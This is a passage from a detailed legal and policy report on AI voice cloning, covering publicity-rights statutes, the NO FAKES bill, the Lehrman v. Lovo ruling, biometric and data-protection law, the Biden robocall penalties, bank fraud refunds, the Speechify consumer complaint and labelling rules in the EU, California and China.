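Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, defines a voice to include a simulation, which closes the gap that the *Midler* court found in California's statute. People are liable if they make someone's voice available to the public knowing that the person hasn't authorised it. The Act protects every individual, though news reports often describe it as a law for artists. Since January 2025, Illinois's publicity law has also covered people who knowingly distribute an unauthorised digital replica to the public. Daniel's message went to two friends, not the public, so he would probably not be liable under either law.

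Congress has considered a national version since 2023. The latest text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give each person a property right over realistic computer-made copies of their voice or appearance. Consent would require a written licence, signed by the person or an authorised representative, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A living adult's licence could last at most ten years. A child's licence could last at most five years, would end at 18 and would need a court's approval. An ordinary user would be liable only if they made a replica public when they knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that the right's owner hadn't authorised it.

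The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September. It had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

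### What a performer's contract must spell out

California's AB 2602 and a matching New York law, both in force since January 2025, protect performers from signing away more than they realise. They make a contract clause unenforceable if it lets a company use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated those rights nor a union agreement covering replicas. Illinois has a similar law.

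Because all three conditions must hold, a vague clause can still be enforceable if the performer's lawyer negotiated it. These laws also apply only between the people who signed the contract, so they give an actor no claim against a stranger who cloned her voice from an audiobook.

### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, took the account of two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, as true, as judges must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before hearing evidence. They said an anonymous customer on the freelance site Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and assured him that they were for internal research only. Another paid Sage $400 for what he called test scripts for radio ads, which he said would stay inside the company.

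The actors allege that both customers worked for Lovo, one of the cloning services that Consumer Reports later tested. The actors found out when they heard a podcast with an artificial narrator that sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was offering subscribers his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". The company maintained that it had permission.

Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) counts 16 claims in the case. The table gives the July 2025 results for the main ones.

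| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Goes ahead |
| New York consumer protection law | Goes ahead |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed |
| Copyright, for using original recordings in presentations | Goes ahead |
| Copyright, for a clone that imitates the voice | Dismissed |
| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could amend it |

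The contract claim survived although the parties had exchanged only chat messages. New York requires a signed document for agreements that can't be completed within a year, and Lovo objected that the messages didn't identify everyone involved. Judge Oetken answered that a screen name can serve as a signature. A freelancer who asks in writing what a recording is for, and keeps the reply, may therefore have a stronger claim under contract law than under any AI statute.

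Oetken saw no reason to exclude voices from trademark protection altogether, and he rejected Lovo's argument that only celebrities can sue. But a trademark mainly identifies who supplies a product, and an actor's voice is the product itself. New York's publicity law suited the actors better because it doesn't require the voice to act as a brand. The ruling allowed the claims under that law to continue, but Lehrman and Sage still had to prove them.

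### Training on a voice and imitating it

Copyright protects a particular recording, but American law expressly allows someone else to make a new recording that imitates its sounds. Mondaq's *Voice Actors Clear Early Legal Hurdle in AI Cloning Suit* describes Judge Oetken's view that the voice actors Lehrman and Sage were in effect seeking copyright in their voices as abstract concepts. Training an AI model is different because the developer has to copy the recordings first, and that copying may infringe copyright unless an exception such as fair use covers it. Crowell's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) also separates the imitation claims, which Oetken dismissed, from the training claims, which he let the actors rewrite.

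People may not own the copyright in recordings of their own voices. A publisher often owns the copyright in an audiobook recording, so the publisher could sue over its use in AI training while the narrator could not.

Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems or other voice technology. According to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026), both companies asked federal judges in the summer of 2026 to dismiss the cases. Such narrators face a difficulty that Lehrman didn't, because a model trained on thousands of people may never produce speech that sounds like any one of them. For example, a narrator with 200 hours among the 6.1 million used to train ZONOS3-Mini would have supplied about one part in 30,000 of the training audio.

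Instant cloning can copy Maya's voice even if no developer has trained a model on it, so a law that required consent only for training wouldn't protect her.

| Legal route | Training on her recordings | Publishing speech that sounds like her |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Breach if the terms ruled it out | Breach if the terms ruled it out |
| US copyright | Possible claim for whoever owns the recordings | No claim if the speech is newly generated |
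| Right of publicity | Weak if nobody can recognise her in the product | Usually the main claim |
| Illinois biometric law | Possible claim if the software extracts a voiceprint | Doesn't regulate the speech itself |
| EU data protection law | The developer needs a legal basis | The publisher needs one too, if listeners can identify her |

### Voiceprints and personal data

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints. Before collecting one, a company has to tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which may be electronic. People can sue directly and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment stops them from claiming again for repeated scans. Texas also regulates voiceprints, but only its attorney general can sue.

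The Illinois law doesn't define a voiceprint. A speaker embedding looks like one, since speaker verification also relies on embeddings, but a cloning company could argue that it uses the embedding to reproduce a voice, not to identify anyone. If the embedding does count as a voiceprint, the law could cover even a clone that never becomes public, such as Maya's, because it regulates collection. The law exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy rules, so it doesn't apply to most banks' voice logins. It also exempts information captured from a patient in a health care setting, so it probably wouldn't apply to a hospital that cloned a patient's voice before surgery.

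Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable person is personal data. Anyone who processes it needs a legal basis, such as the speaker's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the speaker's rights. Consent must be informed and specific, and the speaker can withdraw it. The rules are stricter when software processes a voice to identify someone uniquely, for example by comparing a live reading with a recording. The company then normally needs explicit consent, which Alania-2's makers request separately.

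The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so Daniel is probably exempt. The exemption doesn't extend to companies that supply the tools, so Maya could ask the cloning service to erase her data, complain to a national regulator or sue for compensation. Member states also make exceptions for journalism and artistic expression.

### Denmark, China, India and Japan

Denmark's government published a draft amendment to its copyright law in 2025 that would protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their voice or appearance shared publicly without consent. The draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously harm others. The government proposed 31 March 2026 as the starting date, but that doesn't show that parliament passed the amendment, so it is safer to treat it as a proposal.

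China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, goes further than most countries' laws. It extends the rules on a person's likeness to the voice, and those rules forbid making or publishing a likeness without consent, with exceptions for purposes such as news reporting and private study. Courts must interpret an unclear licence in the person's favour. Maya would have a better case against Daniel there than in New York.

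In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied China's Civil Code to the case of a voice actor who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The company gave her recordings to a software firm, which used them to make a text-to-speech voice. The court held that her right to her voice covered an AI voice that people could recognise as hers, and that owning the copyright in the recordings didn't entitle the company to license a copy of her voice. It awarded her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000).

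Indian courts have acted quickly to protect celebrities' voices. In 2024 the Bombay High Court issued an interim order, which comes before a full trial, against services that offered AI versions of the singer Arijit Singh's voice. India has no dedicated statute on publicity rights, so judges have relied on privacy, trademark and related law. A claimant whose fame is obvious can get an interim order much more easily than an unknown person.

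On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court ruled against the anime voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda in his case against TikTok's operator. He wanted the company to remove more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice, according to The Tokyo Ticker. The court rejected his claim because the videos and the account were already gone, and it didn't decide whether anyone had infringed his rights. It did accept that using a person's voice without permission to exploit its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights, which press reports describe as a first for Japan. The Supreme Court had already recognised such rights for names and portraits. In October the broadcaster NHK reported that the economy ministry was considering mentioning voices explicitly in Japan's unfair competition law.

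### Where patients fit

None of these laws prevents Helen, the ALS patient from the earlier examples, from authorising a clone of her own voice. A written release or licence is in one way easier for her than a live reading, because it needs only a signature or a typed statement.

Old recordings are more complicated, because Helen has rights in her voice but may not own the copyright in the recording. This can happen with recordings made at work, as in Neva's account of the man whose former employer had hours of his training sessions. If the employer supplies the files, a short letter allowing the patient to use them for a clone would remove doubt about permission. A broadcaster or an audiobook publisher may want to set conditions.

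If the NO FAKES bill became law, it would restrict some uses of a donated voice. A woman who speaks with her sister's voice at home would not be affected, because the bill covers only replicas made public. If she gave public lectures or recorded a podcast, she would need a signed licence from her sister and would have to renew it at least every ten years. If the donor were a child, the family would need a court's approval, and the licence would end on the donor's 18th birthday. These limits protect young performers from long contracts, but the bill has no exception for siblings who donate a voice. Recordings made under a licence could stay in use after the licence ended.

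### How broad should the right be?

Performers argue that they need to be able to refuse a copy before it spreads. The country singer Martina McBride testified at a Senate hearing on the bill's 2025 version (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Fans had told her that "Independence Day", her song about domestic violence, helped them leave abusive partners. She feared that someone could use her cloned voice in songs that justify abuse. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, argued that people should be able to get such copies removed without hiring a lawyer.

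Performers also argue that voice clones cost them income. Lovo paid Lehrman once, about as much as a modest voice-over job pays, and according to his complaint thousands of projects may have used the clone instead of hiring him or anyone else. A right limited to celebrities would not have protected him. Senator Chris Coons told the hearing that the sponsors wanted their rules to cover everyone, including people who don't make a living from their voice.

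Free-speech critics worry that a right to stop realistic imitations will also stop legitimate ones. The bill exempts parody, criticism and news, but a comedian may not learn whether a sketch qualifies until after a lawsuit, and a website that receives a complaint has good reason to delete the imitation before checking whether it is exempt. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that a few senators raised First Amendment concerns before the committee vote but thought they could resolve them before the full Senate voted.

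The 2026 version includes a procedure for contesting a removal, intended to answer the critics. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), the person who posted the clip has to send a notarised signature and contact details, and accept that a federal court can hear the case. The website can restore the clip after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues. This is slow for political satire, because a clip removed ten days before an election could not return until after the vote. An anonymous satirist would also have to give a name and address to the politician who complained.

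Kato described a further problem, in which one actor licenses a clone of their voice and a second actor with a similar voice sues over it. The bill requires a replica to be "readily identifiable" as the person, which should exclude vague resemblances. Courts would do better to ask listeners who know the person than to rely on a similarity score.

A property right can also harm the performer who owns it, since a young singer may license her voice to a record company on poor terms. The ten-year limit and the requirement to describe the uses reduce that risk. The committee's version also stops creditors from taking a living person's right through bankruptcy, which could protect a patient with large medical debts.

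Requiring a clear label is one possible compromise, since listeners who know a voice is synthetic are less likely to think the person spoke. It would protect most satire and still forbid fakes that pass as genuine. It wouldn't satisfy McBride, because a labelled song would still use her voice for a message she rejects. It wouldn't satisfy Lehrman either, because a labelled clone could still take work from him. Their objections are persuasive for commercial uses, and requiring consent for advertising and for replacing paid performers would restrict little political speech. Labelled satire deserves more freedom, even when the person imitated objects to it.

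## Which laws target voice fraud and the companies that supply the tools?

If Daniel had used Maya's cloned voice to get money out of her two friends, he would have committed fraud in almost any country. A prosecutor would have to prove that he lied to get the money, but whether he used software, hired an actor or imitated her himself would not matter. In the United States, the usual federal charge is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview by the law firm Wiley, describes a growing number of state laws that add civil or criminal liability for AI impersonation. In Pennsylvania, for example, forging a person's voice can become a felony if the forger uses it for fraud or theft.

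Heavier sentences don't help much when the police can't find the caller, who may be in another country. Governments therefore also regulate the businesses fraudsters need, mainly phone companies and banks. They have only begun to consider regulating the companies that sell voice cloning.

### Calls in an artificial voice

The FCC's 2024 ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" put them under the existing limits on robocalls. Callers must get consent, identify themselves and offer a way to opt out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) warns that callers who break these rules risk an FCC investigation and class actions. The law sets damages at $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, so a company that called 5,000 people without consent could owe at least $2.5 million.

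The ruling matters most for mass calling, because regulators can act without proving that the message was false. It adds little against someone who phones a mother and pretends to have kidnapped her daughter, because that is already a serious crime.

The FCC may let political groups call mobile phones with artificial voices without consent. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, requested this change in 2026, arguing that it would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) replied for the National Consumer Law Center that the change could spread deepfakes of recognisable voices. Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press that some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. The FCC could have ruled as early as late October, but it is unclear whether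 it did.

### The Biden robocall, from call to penalty

The fake Biden calls of January 2024 are the best-documented American case, and they show how little of the law concerns voice cloning itself. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls two days before the New Hampshire primary. He also faked the caller ID so the calls seemed to come from a prominent local Democrat. A court report published by the League of Women Voters (2025) quotes the message: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday."

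In May 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed a $6 million fine for faking the caller ID number, not for copying the president's voice, and it imposed the fine four months later. It also reached a $1 million settlement with Lingo Telecom, the phone company that had put the calls on the network and given their caller ID the highest trust rating.

State prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He admitted creating the calls, but a jury acquitted him on all counts (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). The League and three voters also sued. All three voters had realised that the caller wasn't Biden and had voted, but they argued that the attempt to stop them was itself unlawful.

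| Proceeding | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, faked caller number | Kramer | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| FCC, caller ID rules | Lingo Telecom | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| Criminal trial in New Hampshire | Kramer | Acquitted, June 2025 |
| Voters' lawsuit | Two companies involved in sending the calls | Consent judgment, May 2025 |
| Voters' lawsuit | Kramer | $22,500 default judgment, November 2025 |

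The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) lists the laws behind the voters' lawsuit: the Voting Rights Act, the robocall law and New Hampshire's election laws. Kramer ignored the lawsuit, so the judge ruled against him by default. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he told reporters he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC fine. The government would have to sue him to collect it. The businesses that carried the calls were easier to hold to account than the man who ordered them. The League of Women Voters does not list ElevenLabs, whose software reportedly produced the voice, among the defendants.

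### Pretending to be a bank, or a grandson

An FTC rule in effect since April 2024 bans impersonating a government agency or a business. The rule lets the FTC seek refunds for victims and civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC brought five cases under the rule in its first year, and none appears to have depended on a cloned voice.

The FTC's impersonation rule covers a caller who poses as a bank, but not one who poses as a grandson. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, and asked whether it should also cover companies that supply a tool when they know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use it for impersonation. The agency has not finished that work. In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, Consumer Reports asks it to restart that work and to investigate voice cloning companies under its general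 power over unfair and deceptive trade practices.

Scamming someone by posing as their grandson is already fraud, so the extension would not outlaw anything that is now legal. It would let the FTC seek penalties for a first offence, and its supplier provision could have covered companies that never speak to a victim.

### Who bears the loss after a payment

In the United States, a fraud victim's right to a refund from her bank can depend on who made the transfer. Federal law limits a customer's losses when someone else makes an electronic transfer from her account without permission. If a caller using a cloned voice gets her login code and moves the money himself, she will often lose no more than $50, provided she reports it quickly. If the caller persuades her to send the money herself, the law generally treats the payment as authorised, and the bank does not have to refund her.

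Britain changed this in October 2024, when it began requiring banks to refund people whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to close accounts that criminals use. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless that customer was vulnerable. A British mother who sent £4,000 to a fake kidnapper's account in Leeds should get at least £3,900 back. The Payment Systems Regulator has reported that banks returned nearly 90% of the money covered by the rules in the scheme's first months.

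The British scheme excludes cash, cryptocurrency and payments abroad, so it wouldn't have helped Deborah Del Mastro, who wired her money to Mexico. It covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, but not the large companies that criminals target by impersonating a boss. Opponents of such schemes argue that customers who expect a refund will take less care, and that some will make false claims.

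In the United States, Congress has focused on stopping fraudulent payments rather than refunding them. The STOP Act, a bill to let banks briefly hold suspicious transfers, passed the House Financial Services Committee by 51 votes to 0. Winters supports the bill and argues that it would work well alongside rules making the sending and receiving banks share losses, which could compensate victims when a hold doesn't prevent the loss.

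### Is it unfair to sell cloning with only a tick box?

None of these rules directly requires a cloning company to check that the speaker agreed. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and the state attorneys general to instead apply general consumer law to Speechify, which began as a reading aid for people with dyslexia. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, describes tests of Speechify's ordinary app and Speechify Studio, its product for making voice-overs.

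Studio asked the speaker to read a script but accepted a recording of something else. It then asked for a name and a ticked box. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire message. They also generated a tax threat, a boss's request for gift cards and a grandchild's plea for $5,000 in bail, all without a warning from the software. Cloning in Studio requires a paid plan, but a clone made there also worked in the free app.

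The federation mainly argues that selling cloning this way is an unfair practice. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The second condition is the easiest to meet, because the people whose voices customers copy may never have heard of Speechify. The federation addresses the third by arguing that the practice has little benefit beyond a quicker sign-up, and it suggests live confirmation by the speaker as an affordable alternative. It doesn't weigh the interests of patients who can no longer confirm live, so a regulator that accepted the argument would need to give them another way to consent.

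The first part may be harder to prove because the complaint relies on tests and national fraud figures, not on a scam traced to a Speechify voice. "Likely to cause" means the FTC wouldn't need a traced scam, but a court would probably want to know how much injury a better check would prevent.

The federation also calls the tick box deceptive because it suggests protection that doesn't exist. This argument is less convincing, since the people at risk never see the box. Speechify's advertising is better evidence. Its terms forbid misleading clones without the speaker's explicit consent, but its website offered to "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and promoted an Obama voice simulator for uses such as pranks.

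Speechify could defend itself with Section 230, the American law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The federation answers that Speechify's own model creates the audio, so the company is at least partly its author. The federation cites a 2021 decision, *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which an appeals court let a case go ahead because it concerned an app's design rather than a user's post. That court covers the western states, so its decisions don't bind judges in Miami, where Speechify is based. Speechify could also reply that the customer chooses both the voice and the words.

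The complaint also cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which makes companies liable for supplying a tool if its main purpose is to copy people's voices without authorisation. A company that sells cloning for audiobooks and dubbing will argue that the tool's main purpose is lawful, so this rule applies more clearly to a website built to imitate one singer than to Speechify.

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have acted publicly on the complaint. Speechify's stricter reading test would address part of the complaint, but a regulator could still pursue past conduct.

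The FTC looks unlikely to take the lead. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews, on the theory that supplying the means of deception is unlawful. In December 2025 it set aside the resulting order, which Winters's organisation called a "corporate pardon". If the FTC no longer wants to hold a review generator responsible for what its customers might do, it has little reason to treat a voice generator differently. State attorneys general can bring their own cases under state consumer law.

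### What Congress has asked the companies

On 16 April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video software company VEED. She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, whether it blocks phrases that scammers commonly use, and how often it catches a clone made without consent before anyone can use it. She also asked how often its block on famous voices succeeds and whether its contracts make customers liable for misuse. Answers would fill many of the gaps in the evidence on providers' checks.

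Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) notes that nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing. ElevenLabs told Axios that it had comprehensive safeguards, including the block on celebrities and public figures, and that it used both software and people to look for violations. The other three did not immediately comment. No full reply from any of them appears to be public. In November, Hassan told Marketplace's *Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?* (2026) that the private sector had "a spotty record" on scams. She considered banks more experienced than social media companies, and said that at least eight federal agencies shared responsibility but did not coordinate well.

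On 29 July 2026, the Senate's committee on aging held a hearing on AI and fraud against older people, with Del Mastro among the witnesses. Winters asked Congress to require authentication and consent safeguards before a company lets customers clone a real person's voice. He also opposed any federal ban on state AI laws, which would leave victims without state or federal protection.

The bills discussed around the hearing are more modest. Legis1 describes one bill to study the threats AI poses to older Americans and another to create a single federal website for reporting scams. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, lists a bill for a national strategy against scams and one requiring chatbots and voice assistants to disclose that they are AI. None of these bills, as described, would require cloning companies to check consent. The NO FAKES bill would make online platforms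 liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). But it covers copies made public, and a fraudster's phone call is private.

### The case against a duty on providers

Providers can point out that they already ban fraud and close offenders' accounts, and that a strict duty would mainly burden honest customers. A criminal who fails a consent check can download an open model without one. If most criminals did so, a legal duty would prevent little fraud while making cloning harder for patients, narrators and small studios. That would weaken the claim of injury and strengthen the claim of benefits under the FTC's test.

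Brookman's judgement that most criminals use commercial tools counts against this argument. Neither a tick box nor a ban in the terms of service will deter somebody planning fraud. The evidence supports requiring a real check, with an exception for people who cannot speak, but it is too limited to show how many scams this would prevent.

### Who must label synthetic speech

Lawmakers have moved faster to require labels than to require consent. The marking and disclosure duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, described earlier, took effect on 2 August 2026. Under a deal EU negotiators reached in May, providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

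The Act exempts most free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. A developer who gives away a finished cloning tool must therefore ensure that it marks its output, although anyone who downloads the code may be able to remove that step.

A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. The first draft, from December 2025, combined signed metadata with an inaudible watermark because neither is reliable enough alone. It also proposed a spoken disclaimer for audio-only deepfakes. The Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. Neural codecs and deliberate attacks easily remove watermarks, so companies and regulators may disagree about what is feasible for speech.

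China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require both a label people can notice and one hidden in the file's metadata. For audio, the noticeable label can be a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. A provider may leave out the audible label if the customer asks, accepts responsibility for labelling and lets the provider keep a record for at least six months. Online platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. The rules set no fines of their own and rely on penalties in other laws.

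China also comes closest to a consent duty for providers. Under other rules from 2023, a company that offers voice editing must prompt its customer to inform the person whose voice is edited and get that person's separate consent. It must also verify the customer's identity, for example through a phone number or identity document. But the company only has to remind the customer about consent, so it could meet that part of the rules with something close to a tick box.

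California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after legislators delayed it by seven months. It covers providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. These providers must embed a hidden record of the provider, the system and the time of creation in the audio they generate, let customers add a visible or audible label, and offer a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

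From January 2027, California will also forbid websites from knowingly offering downloads of generative AI systems that don't add these hidden records. This is one of the few rules aimed at the distribution of open models. It could make cloning software that doesn't add the records harder to find on major sites, but copies will remain on people's computers and on sites abroad.

Such labels help most with recordings that people post online. On a phone call, only an audible label would warn the listener, and a fraudster will choose software that doesn't add one.

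| Place | Must a provider check consent? | Must it mark synthetic speech? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | No specific duty | No | FCC for calls; FTC for unfair trade; Justice Department for fraud |
| California | No specific duty | Yes, if it has over a million monthly users | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels |
| European Union | No specific check, but data protection law requires a legal basis | Yes | National AI and data protection authorities |
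| Britain | No specific check, but data protection law requires a legal basis | No | Police for fraud; payments regulator for refunds; data protection regulator |
| China | It must prompt the customer to get consent | Yes, audibly by default and in metadata | Internet regulator, with police and other ministries |

No penalty for unmarked cloned speech appears to be public yet in the European Union or California, where the marking duties are only months old. China's internet regulator reported in June 2025 that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against misuse, including unauthorised face and voice copying. It did not say how many of them cloned voices, and the campaign began before the labelling rules took effect. In the United States, the FCC's penalties over the Biden call remain the clearest enforcement result, and no federal agency is known to have penalised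 a company for letting a customer clone a voice without consent.
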